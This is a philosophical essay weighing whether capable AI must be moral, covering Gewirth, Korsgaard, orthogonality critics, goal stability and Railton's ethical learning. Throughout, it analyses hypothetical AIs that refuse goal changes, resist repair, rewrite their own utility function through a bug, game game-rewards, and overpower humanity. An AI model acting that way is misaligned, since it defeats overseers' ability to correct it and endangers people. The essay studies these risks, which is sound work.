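Kornai wanted to use Gewirth's argument to make AI safe. He looks for limits that hold for every AI, whatever its abilities or goals, so that nobody has to predict what a particular one would do. For example, no AI will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that a computer can check, hoping to bind AI systems to morality just as tightly. He thinks only mathematics could be reliable enough. He estimates that safety from extinction allows at most one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations, while the best physical measurements are accurate to about one part in 10<sup>12</sup>.

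He says that if the argument proved free of error, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for any AI able to understand it. Armstrong gives Kornai's proposal as one reason he thought the thesis needed an explicit defence.

The comparison with geometry fails because the theorem about the circle rules out an event, whereas Gewirth's would rule out only a consistent set of judgements. An AI can't square the circle even if it doesn't believe the theorem, but it can still kill people if it doesn't accept Gewirth's conclusion, or if it accepts the conclusion and ignores it. Kornai recognises much of this. He grants that anyone can ignore a sound argument, though they contradict themselves by doing so, and he calls that consequence "relatively mild".

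He also worries that an AI might not recognize people as agents. Few people hesitate to poison termites, and conquerors have often called their victims subhuman. This seems the least serious of his worries. An AI trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would plan against it, and it could hardly do that without recognizing that they have purposes, though an AI that was dangerous only by accident might never recognize this.

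Kornai later applied the idea to language models in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025), the slides for a talk. The slides suggest that it would not be hard to turn these models into agents that set their own goals, and that such an agent would submit to Gewirth's principle by announcing itself as one. But a language model can produce the sentence "I set my own goals" whether or not it is true, and it is unclear why producing it should bind the model to anything.

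### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard starts from reflection rather than from what an agent needs. A person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. To answer, she relies on some conception of herself that she values, perhaps as a mother, a teacher or a citizen. She could give up any one of these conceptions, but she couldn't give up all of them and still have reasons. She needs some such conception because she is a reflective creature who can't act without reasons. So if she values anything, Korsgaard argues, she must value being that kind of creature, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.

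So far this gives a person reason to value only *her own* humanity. The next step is the claim that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If you call my name in the street, I can't hear it as mere noise; I have to treat it as a reason to stop, even if I then walk on. When a victim asks his tormentor how he would like it if someone did the same to him, the tormentor hears a reason that he would give in the victim's place. If reasons are shareable like this, your humanity gives me the same reasons that mine does.

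Critics have attacked both stages. In the first, Korsgaard infers that our reflective nature is valuable from the claim that it makes other things valuable to us. That doesn't follow in general, since illness makes medicine valuable but this doesn't mean we should value illness. G. A. Cohen added that a Mafioso might reflect on his life, endorse his code of strength and honour, and feel bound by it to do terrible things. Korsgaard replied that further reflection would lead him to value humanity, but this reply succeeds only if the first stage of her argument does.

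The second stage confuses understanding a reason with having it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to trade queens, but this gives her no reason to help him. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could understand why people want to live without having a reason to help them live.

The maximiser also might never start on this route. It does evaluate its impulses in a sense, since it drops any plan that would produce fewer paperclips than another, but it never considers whether paperclips give it a reason to act. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes Korsgaard's view that we "constitute ourselves as agents" by choosing according to principles of practical reason, especially moral ones. People need principles partly because they have many conflicting impulses and would otherwise act like a crowd. The maximiser has only one goal, so it has no conflicting impulses to unify.

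### Why be an agent?

David Enoch argues in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) that even if Gewirth or Korsgaard is right and agency comes with moral standards built in, we could still ask why anyone should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever feature is supposed to bring the moral standards. The shmagent can accept that it isn't an agent and that its movements aren't actions, and carry on as before.

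Enoch compares agency to chess. The rules determine which move is correct, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should get up and leave. The correct move matters only if she has some reason to be playing, and that reason doesn't come from the rules. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise matter only to someone who has an independent reason to be an agent. He adds in *Shmagency revisited* that without such a reason, these standards may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

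The usual reply is that nobody can opt out of agency the way a player can quit chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two reasons. First, every other activity takes place within agency, including giving up chess and even deciding whether to end one's life. Second, someone who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, so she is using the capacity she claims to be questioning.

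Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also defends the Kantian strategy, but he thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep, and a fatal accident ends it permanently. We can leave it on purpose only by acting, but that doesn't make it inescapable, any more than an office is a prison because a man must do something in it to leave. Silverstein's own reply is that only agents can have reasons. The standards of agency settle whether an agent should remain one, and the question makes no sense for a being that is not an agent, since such a being has no reasons for or against anything. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that agency could give agents binding reasons even if nobody had any reason to be an agent. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from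 Agential Self-Understanding*, defends Gewirth's method against Enoch by presenting morality as part of what an agent must accept to understand what it is.

These replies are reasonable as accounts of where moral authority comes from, but they are much less useful for working out whether a machine will kill us. Ferrero admits that beings wholly indifferent to the standards of agency can exist. He says they pose no threat to his theory because they can't raise an objection to it, just as a parrot that has learned to recite an objection isn't raising one. Silverstein compares them to squirrels, which do all sorts of things without doing any of them for a reason. But the catastrophe argument doesn't depend on whether the paperclip maximiser can object to a theory of agency. Even if it does nothing for a reason, in Silverstein's sense, it can still run a steel company.

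Both philosophers deny that a shmagent would be much like an agent, which would help the Kantian. Ferrero thinks that a being with no regard for these standards could keep up the appearance of acting intentionally only in extraordinary circumstances. Silverstein compares imagining an agent without the essential feature of agency to imagining chess without the board, the pieces or the rules. If they are right, and if planning a takeover requires real agency, then any AI able to carry one out would be an agent and would fall under the moral standards.

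### What kind of agent an AI would be

Whether they are right depends on how much we require of an "agent". In a thin sense, an agent is anything that chooses its behaviour to bring about some result. A paperclip maximiser is obviously an agent in this sense, but, as the trouble with step 4 shows, it is very hard to derive anyone's rights from this kind of agency. In a thick sense, an agent is something that can step back from its goals, ask whether they are worth pursuing, and answer to others for what it does. A derivation from this kind of agency can use stronger premises, but it is not obvious that a dangerous AI would have to be this kind of agent. The Kantian needs a single sense of "agent" that both supports the derivation and applies to any dangerous AI.

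According to *Agency and Responsibility*, Korsgaard uses "agent" in a fairly thick sense, though she never settles on a single definition. At one point she describes agents as the originators of their actions. The fact that developers gave an AI its goals doesn't show that it can't originate its actions, since evolution and our parents gave us many of our goals. A better reason to doubt that an AI is an agent in this sense is that it may have no way of questioning the goal it ended up with.

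Kornai seems at first to choose the thin sense. He says that any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in the standard technical sense, has the essential features of agency. But he also says that a system with a compulsion too strong for it to override is an instrument rather than a real agent, and that its maker is responsible for what it does. A machine that can't help maximising paperclips would then be an instrument, and Gewirth's argument wouldn't apply to it. Kornai therefore concludes that semi-autonomous systems are the main threat.

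An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) makes the same point about Kantian arguments in general. Even if all rational agents would converge on the same values, this would apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine might have none of these and still be extremely good at getting its way.

### Being committed and acting on it

If an AI is an agent in the thick sense and the derivation is sound, the AI is committed to respecting people. But it is committed only in the way that someone who believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale is committed to believing that Moby Dick is a mammal. She may never put the two beliefs together, or she may do so and still not care about the conclusion.

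People often live with contradictions. Kornai's example is anyone who says "I know I shouldn't, but" over a slice of cheesecake. He also quotes Robert Nozick's remark that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational "can skip away happily". The regimes Kornai cites as exceptions to moral restraint, the Third Reich and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, were full of agents in the thick sense. If Gewirth is right, those agents were all contradicting themselves, and this did very little to stop them.

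A Kantian can fairly reply that a superintelligence would be more consistent than we are. It would probably be more consistent about steel prices, because mistakes about those would leave it with fewer paperclips. But a clash between the rights it claims and the way it treats others does it no harm unless somebody can punish it. If it did want to remove the clash, it could either start respecting people or stop claiming rights for itself and simply guard its power supply. Gewirth says an agent can't take the second option, but that brings us back to step 4.

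So the Kantian has the same problem as the conditional internalist, who says that moral judgements motivate anyone who is rational. Both can say how a rational AI would behave, but they still have to show that a dangerous AI would be rational in their sense.

Kornai answers that other AI systems would enforce the principle. He hopes for a further theorem, that no system of reasoning can be stronger than its rivals unless it too proves Gewirth's conclusion. The most capable AI systems would then be the moral ones, and they would restrain the rest. He calls these remarks speculative. Even with the theorem, we would need a reason to think that systems able to *prove* the conclusion would also obey it.

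### What a defender has to deny

In a 2010 discussion of machines that design ever more intelligent machines, David Chalmers took seriously Kant's view that full rationality brings full morality. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a morality explosion. The resulting systems would be "supermoral" and presumably kind to us. But Chalmers also thought that later systems might reject the values of the systems that built them as irrational, which would make it harder for us to determine what the later systems cared about.

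He also saw ways the reasoning could fail. An agent may be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not grow with intelligence. Or reason may rule out some values without favouring moral ones. He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

To reject premise 2 on Kantian grounds, someone has to believe four things about every AI that could overpower humanity:

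- It would be an agent in whatever sense the derivation requires.
- Being such an agent would commit it to respecting the freedom and well-being of other agents.
- It would recognize human beings as agents.
- It would act on the commitment, even when breaking it would get the AI much more of what it wants.

A defender of premise 2 has to deny that all four hold for every such AI. One possible exception is enough, although premise 3 also requires that exceptions be likely enough to matter. She doesn't need the whole orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon point out that the thesis, as they read it, goes much further than denying the Kantian idea that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical. It also denies any link between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. She can accept that link and still deny that reflection always leads an AI to spare people.

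It matters which of the four claims she denies. If she denies the second, she gives up neutrality, because she is saying that Kantian ethics is false, or at least that these derivations of it are. There are good grounds for denying it, but she doesn't need to. She can allow that the Kantian may be right about what binds rational agents and instead deny the first or the fourth, which are claims about how capable systems must work. A moderate Kantian, who thinks that wrongdoers are irrational but knows that there are many of them, can agree with her. She can't accommodate a Kantian who thinks that any AI irrational enough to try to kill everyone would be too irrational to succeed.

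To answer that Kantian, she has to defend the separability claim, that an AI can be capable enough to be dangerous without being moved by moral truth. Chalmers's remarks suggest that she shouldn't take this claim for granted. He agreed that designers could build systems that keep their goals separate from their reasoning, at least on a small scale. But he didn't think it was obvious that all AI systems would work that way, that human minds do, or that it would be a good way to build a powerful AI.

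## Can the argument speak of capability and leave rationality out?

Premise 2 is the claim that a very capable AI could have final goals that leave no room for people. Its defender can accept the moralist's use of the word "rational". If no fully rational agent would kill people for their atoms, then a paperclip maximiser is not fully rational. But as Bostrom argued, it could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and those abilities would make it dangerous. So the defender can speak only of capability and leave open what a fully rational agent would do.

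This replaces neutrality on each view with the separability claim. Let *C* be the claim that an AI is capable enough to overpower humanity, and *M* the claim that moral truth moves it. To defend premise 2 this way, the argument's proponent needs *C* and not-*M* to be possible together. To defend premise 3, that dangerous goals are likely enough to matter, she also needs P(not-*M* | *C*) to be more than tiny. Both requirements are much weaker than the orthogonality thesis, but a Kantian who thinks a murderous AI would be too irrational to succeed has to reject even the first. The advantage is that the dispute is now about how capable minds work, which evidence can help resolve.

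### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of their short version of the catastrophe argument, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind that people have, in a greater amount. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal that the system already has. They mark the difference with subscripts:

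- Superintelligent<sub>g</sub> AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence<sub>i</sub> can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent<sub>g,i</sub> AI poses an existential risk.

This is the same mistake as reasoning that banks lend money, the river has two banks, and therefore the river lends money. The mistake remains even though general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the AI's mind, and the other parts might still restrict its goals.

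The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both meanings. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful. They list four things a defender of the thesis could say about a generally intelligent AI: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the result. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

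If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes the doubtful step. Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they deal with nothing beyond the board. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says a robot would realise it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon answer that a machine that can realise this has already looked beyond its task. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to be like the general. They ask why an AI that can see what is relevant to winning would stop before it saw that it should reflect on whether to win.

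The example of an improved AlphaGo is meant to show how odd it would be for a system to be able to think about some of these things but not others. People who warn of catastrophe assume it could think that it might rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win once it is switched off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances. Apparently they don't assume it could also think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering, or that some things matter more than Go.

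The example of the general doesn't support this conclusion very well. When she gives up a battle, she does it to win the war, so her wide view still serves a goal she hasn't questioned. Generals sometimes conclude that a war isn't worth winning, but usually because they care about something else, such as their soldiers' lives. The example shows that an AI needs a wide view to be dangerous, but not that a wide view would give it a new final goal.

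### Thoughts that the AI has no use for

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental until someone gives a clear counterexample.

The line between the two lists of thoughts looks less arbitrary once we split the thoughts on the second list into parts. One such thought is that stabbing the human player hurts her and is therefore something to avoid. A program could hardly plan violence without the fact that stabbing hurts her. That stabbing is therefore something to avoid is a further claim, which the AI could accept without having any use for it.

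Dung similarly answers that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon do discuss an AI with moral insight and no moral motivation, and they point out that assuming such an AI makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They are right, which gives a defender good reason to rely on the separability claim instead. They also say, fairly, that the assumption needs a substantial argument.

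Häggström takes their four possibilities in turn. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because it can do whatever people can. It must also act on any goal it adopts, because he defines an AI's goal as what the AI acts to achieve. He thinks it would rarely revise its final goal, however often it reflected on it. He suggests that our own flexibility is a kind of confusion. We try out one final goal after another because we don't know what ours are, whereas the AI knows what it wants. He thinks the human most like the AI is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

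Häggström's reply assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He admits that this makes it partly circular against anyone who believes the Moral Realism Tall Order. The reply does show that the catastrophe argument can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, so the argument is valid, though its premises are still disputed.

Müller and Cannon allow that there may be a continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that some technical design might fall in between. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, though they don't regard it as superintelligence. A defender who talks about capability doesn't need to call it superintelligence either.

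### Why an AI might keep its goal

Arbital explains goal stability with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone murdered, and he foresees that he would murder people if he took the pill, so he refuses it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a change that made it care about people's welfare instead of paperclips. It compares the number of paperclips, *N*, that it expects under each option, and E[*N* | keep the goal] is nearly always higher than E[*N* | change the goal]. Whether it would be glad of the change afterwards doesn't affect the comparison.

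An agent can sometimes serve its goal by changing it. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens a paperclip maximiser, which can get a mountain of paperclips if it stops wanting them. He notes that giving in is rational on the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems not to be rational on functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory that appeals partly because it protects agents from this kind of blackmail. The maximiser gives in because of the paperclips on offer, and would do so just as readily if the new goal were wicked.

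*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. At each step in its model, an agent chooses both an action and the utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, that it will use next. Everitt and colleagues conclude that letting the agent choose its utility function is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

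Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that always gives the maximum score. An agent that judged the future by whatever function it would have by then would type the command. After that, it would only have to make sure that nobody restored the old function. An agent that judged by its present function would see that the command wins no games and leave the bug alone. Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent of the second sort will not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that one of the agent's best policies leaves the function alone. They define agents for which essentially all the best policies do.

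*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) says that many learning systems don't meet these conditions. Model-free agents, which learn which actions bring reward without predicting what will happen, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Agents that use Q-learning, a common training method, don't predict how a modification would affect their later behaviour. And a reward function that a system has learned, rather than been given, might favour modifications. So a capable system won't necessarily protect its goal.

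This weakens the case for goal stability but doesn't make an AI more likely to be good. The chess agent that typed the command has abandoned its old goal, and anyone who tries to repair the agent is now a threat to it.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has, because the agent no longer has that goal. For example, a man who stops wanting to climb Everest isn't being irrational when he sells his boots.

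That seems right, but a defender who no longer uses the word "rational" can accept it. She is predicting what an agent will do if it selects whatever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Such an agent will rank giving up on paperclips very low, whether or not giving up would be irrational. The timing problem does show that her prediction depends on how the agent selects its actions, since an agent that selected them differently could lose its goal without making any mistake.

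Southan, Ward and Semler also point out that an agent that believes it would be wrong to bring something about might have a reason not to become the kind of agent that will do it. But they add that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, so an argument for goal preservation can't assume it either. The Gandhi example therefore needs care, because much of its appeal comes from his refusal to become a murderer. A paperclip maximiser has no such scruple and can only compare how many paperclips would result from keeping its goal or changing it.

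### What if the AI has to work out what its goal is?

To compare those two numbers, an AI needs a definite idea of what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks it won't start with one. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that would snap when used? Does a clip count if it could never hold paper, because all the paper and everyone who might have used it have been turned into paperclips? Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.

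Learning a final goal seems impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips can test an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by whether it leads to more paperclips. If it tests its final goal against some further standard, that standard was already its real final goal. Without such a standard, any change to the final goal is arbitrary, and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) still treats this as a problem for designers.

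Yet people seem to do it. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it. Petersen's solution is that coherence can serve as the standard, because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. A goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, for example, needs revising. He doesn't claim that coherence alone makes an agent moral, since he accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula seems possible. His argument needs several more steps:

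1. An AI that plans coherently has to cooperate with its future selves.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so the line between a future self and a descendant hardly matters. What unites these agents is a shared goal, which makes them a "teleological thread", a phrase that Petersen takes from Bostrom.
3. The thread also runs backwards to the people who designed the AI. It can guess why they wanted paperclips, and will settle on making useful ones.
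4. The designers belong to further threads, with no sharp lines between their goals and other people's. The AI therefore has to look for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Petersen is right that goals of any complexity are too hard to write down. This point fits systems that learn from human text and feedback better than the usual picture of a programmer typing in a goal does. It also shows a gap in the argument from goal stability, because an AI can't protect a goal it hasn't yet settled on.

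The third step is much weaker. An AI that is trying to find out what its designers meant will care why they wanted paperclips. But an AI whose half-formed goal is about something else can learn their intentions and treat them only as facts about its origin. A woman may discover that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm, and still not want to be a farmer. The step works only if somebody gives the AI the aim of doing what its designers intended, which is a large part of what safety researchers are trying to achieve.

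The fourth step has a similar problem. If a shared goal is what unites a thread, people who object to being raw material for paperclips seem to be outside it. Petersen answers that until goals are settled, there is no fact about who shares a thread with whom. But then the AI has no more reason to include these people than to leave them out. It might also reach coherence more easily by ignoring most of the conflicting goals than by reconciling them.

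Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent. He admits that his argument depends on many claims all being true, and that it may not cover simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, an AI with the goal of maximising the number of such paperclips would leave us "in serious trouble".

Even if reflection changes an AI's goals, there may be several stable goals it could end up with, as Häggström suggests. Developers would then have to find out which are good for people and make sure that an AI starts close enough to one of those. The stable goals might also all be bad. According to the Arbital editors, who say they may be misquoting him, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the idea that only some goals can survive reflection in a powerful AI, and that goals friendly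 to people may not be among them. One possible reason is that an AI that retrains itself may be able to check only goals about its own sensory data.

### Ideal agents with any goal

So far the defender has only been answering objections, and she also needs positive reasons to believe the separability claim. The cleanest ones come from mathematics. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described, considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

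Σ<sub>h</sub> *w*(*h*) · E[*R* | *a*, *h*],

where *w*(*h*) is the weight that it gives to hypothesis *h* after seeing the evidence, and *R* is its total future reward. According to Armstrong, no other agent is better at maximising rewards, apart from a finite constant. The formula works in the same way whatever *R* rewards, so someone could attach the signal to acts of kindness or to paperclips.

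This shows that choosing well doesn't logically require a moral goal. It shows less about machines, because no computer can run AIXI. Arbital adds that AIXI-tl, a version that could in principle run on a computer, can have goals only about its sensory data. It could pursue a signal that usually goes with paperclips, but not the paperclips themselves. Müller and Cannon point out that neither version can revise its own rewards.

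The Arbital article answers that researchers have also described agents that can reflect on themselves and keep their preferences, again with any utility function. As of early 2017, the computing time for these agents was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If the number of steps grows as 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, a proposition of size 10 takes about 10<sup>308</sup> steps. The article argues that anyone who thinks all AI systems will end up valuing all sapient life has to believe that people can make these methods efficient for an AI that protects sapient life but never for one that makes paperclips.

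That would be a strange fact about computing, but she doesn't have to believe it. She can say that efficient minds won't be versions of these formulas that need less computation. A mind that developers train might have no separate place for a utility function, so nobody could swap one goal for another and leave everything else as it was. The article acknowledges that it could be wrong in a related way. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could keep wanting them only by failing to notice how pointless they were, and if this failure made it less intelligent.

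### Designers and oracles

Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to real ones by imagining an agent with AIXI's resources and a goal *G*. The agent tries to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve *G*. If the agent could succeed, such an AI is physically possible, even though the agent itself isn't. Anyone who denies that such an AI is possible has to say that the agent would fail, and that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years trying. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that the AI could exist, and the AI might be far beyond anything people could find or build.

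He then considers designers who could build a superintelligence and want it to have goal *G*. If every superintelligence ends up with one of a few goals, these designers will nearly always fail, even if they know about the problem and do all they can to prevent it. Designers with immoral goals would deliberately program the AI not to care about morality, and Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that all of them would fail. People have badly wanted perpetual-motion machines too, and none has worked, but physics explains why. Anyone who thinks the AI designers must fail needs a similar explanation.

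Armstrong acknowledges that his argument is weaker against the claim that superintelligences built by people could never have certain large categories of goals. If true, that claim would refute the orthogonality thesis, but it would threaten the separability claim only if those categories included every dangerous goal. He also asks why designers who can't give an AI the goal they want should expect it to end up with one of only a few goals. Accidents and mistakes could just as well produce a much wider range.

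His best argument is about an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with goal *G*. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and take the one that best achieved *G*, so the whole system would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this can't happen has to deny that oracles are possible. But every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be odd if this ability worked only for good goals.

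The argument doesn't need the human-level AI, because a cruel dictator could ask the questions instead, and nobody doubts that cruel dictators can exist. Its weak point is that a questioner of ordinary intelligence can ask only about plans he thinks of. To get superhuman plans, he would have to ask which of all possible plans would best achieve *G*, and the oracle would then be doing most of the planning. An opponent could say that anything able to answer that question would understand what the dictator was planning and refuse to help, but she would still have to explain why no one could build an oracle that answers anyway.

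Armstrong claims only to have made the orthogonality thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. He defends a weaker claim about those agents, that high intelligence barely constrains their final goals.

Dung looks for evidence in existing methods. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise rewards that its developers define, and the same methods can make it excellent at collecting almost any kind of reward. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points, instead of playing the game as intended. Becoming more skilled helped them collect points but didn't make the points worth having. If a system's rewards determine its final goal, as Dung tentatively suggests, this looks like orthogonality in practice.

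But a system that moves in circles in a video game has a narrow skill, and the separability claim is about systems with broad abilities. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems whatever rewards they used, and whether his point extends to systems trained in other ways. Peter Railton has suggested that a system may need to learn about morality to learn well about other things. If he is right, developers might find it hard to build a broadly capable AI that is indifferent to morality, even though such an AI is possible.

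## Does moral understanding tend to bring moral motivation in people and AI models?

Premise 2 of the catastrophe argument is that a very capable AI could have goals that leave no room for people, and premise 3 is that such goals are likely enough to matter. The possibility of a broadly capable AI that is indifferent to morality is enough for premise 2, but such an AI could still be too unlikely to worry about. Supporting premise 3 therefore requires evidence about how minds acquire their goals, and about people and machines that seem to know what is right but don't do it.

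### From possible to likely

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that accuses defenders of switching between the two premises separates three claims. The weakest is that almost any goal could in theory be combined with high intelligence. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of hostile AI. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about what it wants. In the essay's poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 readers chose the strongest claim. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an option about what is possible. The polls are tiny, but they suggest that the name "orthogonality" misleads people.

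Arbital states even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents can exist: creating an intelligent agent with a given goal need be no harder than pursuing the goal itself. That might be true for a designer who understood minds thoroughly, but today's developers train AI models rather than designing them in that way, and find out afterward what they have made.

P(not-*M* | *C*), the probability that moral truth doesn't motivate an AI capable of overpowering humanity, depends on how people build such systems, so we can't estimate it by counting possible goals. The strongest claim matters because it supports a quick argument for doom based on such a count. Only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so an AI with a goal drawn at random would almost certainly be hostile. But nobody draws goals at random. Similarly,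 nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but language models nearly always write sentences because their training favours them.

A critic can therefore accept premise 2 and reject premise 3 without taking a position in metaethics. She might point out that hardly any software engineers want to wipe out humanity, and guess that humane goals will be about as easy to build as any others. An error theorist could agree, since the AI wouldn't have to be moved by moral truth. It would be enough if training gave it an ordinary concern for people. The forum essay offers this as a hope that nobody has shown to be unreasonable, and grants that any remaining uncertainty is a reason for some concern.

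### Railton on learning and ethics

A more ambitious critic would say that capable systems will tend to care about ethics because of how learning works. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives the best version of this idea. He describes what he calls responsiveness to ethically relevant features, a reliable capacity to notice things like harm or unfairness and respond to them appropriately. He suggests that this capacity may share a basis with the capacity to respond to evidence, in which case removing it would seriously damage the AI's ability to solve other problems. If engineers could simply add it to a finished AI, someone could remove it without such damage.

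His case begins with babies. Other people matter more to a baby than anything else around her, so she has to learn to predict them by working out what they want and believe. She predicts them better once she can represent their point of view as distinct from her own, and ethical judgement needs that ability too. She also has to trust people before she has any evidence that they are trustworthy, because she can't get that evidence without first trusting them. By their second year, toddlers will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without a reward. At three or four, they will resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Adults teach children surprisingly little of this directly.

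Railton compares this with the way some AI systems learn grammar from large amounts of text, although nobody has programmed any grammar into them. They might learn the ethical structure of situations in the same way, by observing people.

Railton also tries variations of the trolley problem on his students. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You can save them by waving them off the track, but another man will follow the same gesture onto the track and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the students say you should wave. In another, you can save the five only by beckoning to a large man, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60 and 70 per cent say you shouldn't beckon. The students also say they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but generally not for waving. Railton thinks they are asking what kind of person would do such a thing,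 and so are using their general understanding of people. He admits that these were not controlled experiments.

Most of this evidence suggests only that a good general learner will come to understand ethics. The other half of the hypothesis is that a mind which ignored ethics would be worse at learning physics or strategy. For that half, Railton relies mainly on research about psychopaths, which found that they have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He concedes that "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting everyone else's trust, but answers that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building and sustaining one.

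That is true, but people have already built the community and written down much of what it knows, so a language model learns from centuries of human cooperation without having cooperated with anybody. Railton closes with the hope that a superintelligence would see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". This is weaker still, because it gives the AI a reason to cooperate only while it needs partners.

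Dung objects that Railton's evidence is about moral reasoning, which a paperclip maximiser could master without changing its goal. This is a good objection if the AI's goal is already settled. But Railton is talking about learning, and a system that acquires its goals and abilities together might acquire humane goals in the process.

Dung's point that reinforcement learning works with almost any reward answers this more directly, though the method has a few practical limits. For example, a system can't learn from rewards that are too rare. Dung is less sure about systems that learn only by imitating examples, since some philosophers deny that these have goals at all. Commercial language models learn in both ways. They first learn to predict human text, and Railton's kind of ethical learning could happen at this stage. Developers then reward them for certain answers. Researchers can test how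 much of the ethical learning would survive a bad choice of rewards.

### Would competition weed out pointless goals?

Even if developers can give an AI almost any goal, it might not keep that goal when competing with other AI systems. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that we shouldn't expect one to last. It would have to keep its concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely, and go on wanting paperclips after learning that the desire was an accident of its training. Rivals that wanted power or intelligence for its own sake would have neither problem. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, where the pencil may stay up for a while but won't right itself once it falls.

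An obvious objection is that a paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips and spend the next thousand years acquiring power. The 2026 post replies that this shows only that the maximiser could behave like its rivals for now, not that its motives would survive continual self-modification. The post's argument also depends on there being rivals. The post accepts that an AI with a stupid goal might win first and eliminate the competition, and calls this the real crux. It answers that holding on to total control would itself be a very hard problem that kept rewarding intelligence. That may be true, but people would be no better off if the maximiser lost control after a million years.

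It isn't clear that competition favours intelligence. One commenter notes that ants thrive without it, and suggests that huge numbers of simple programs that replicated quickly and copied useful features from each other might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones.

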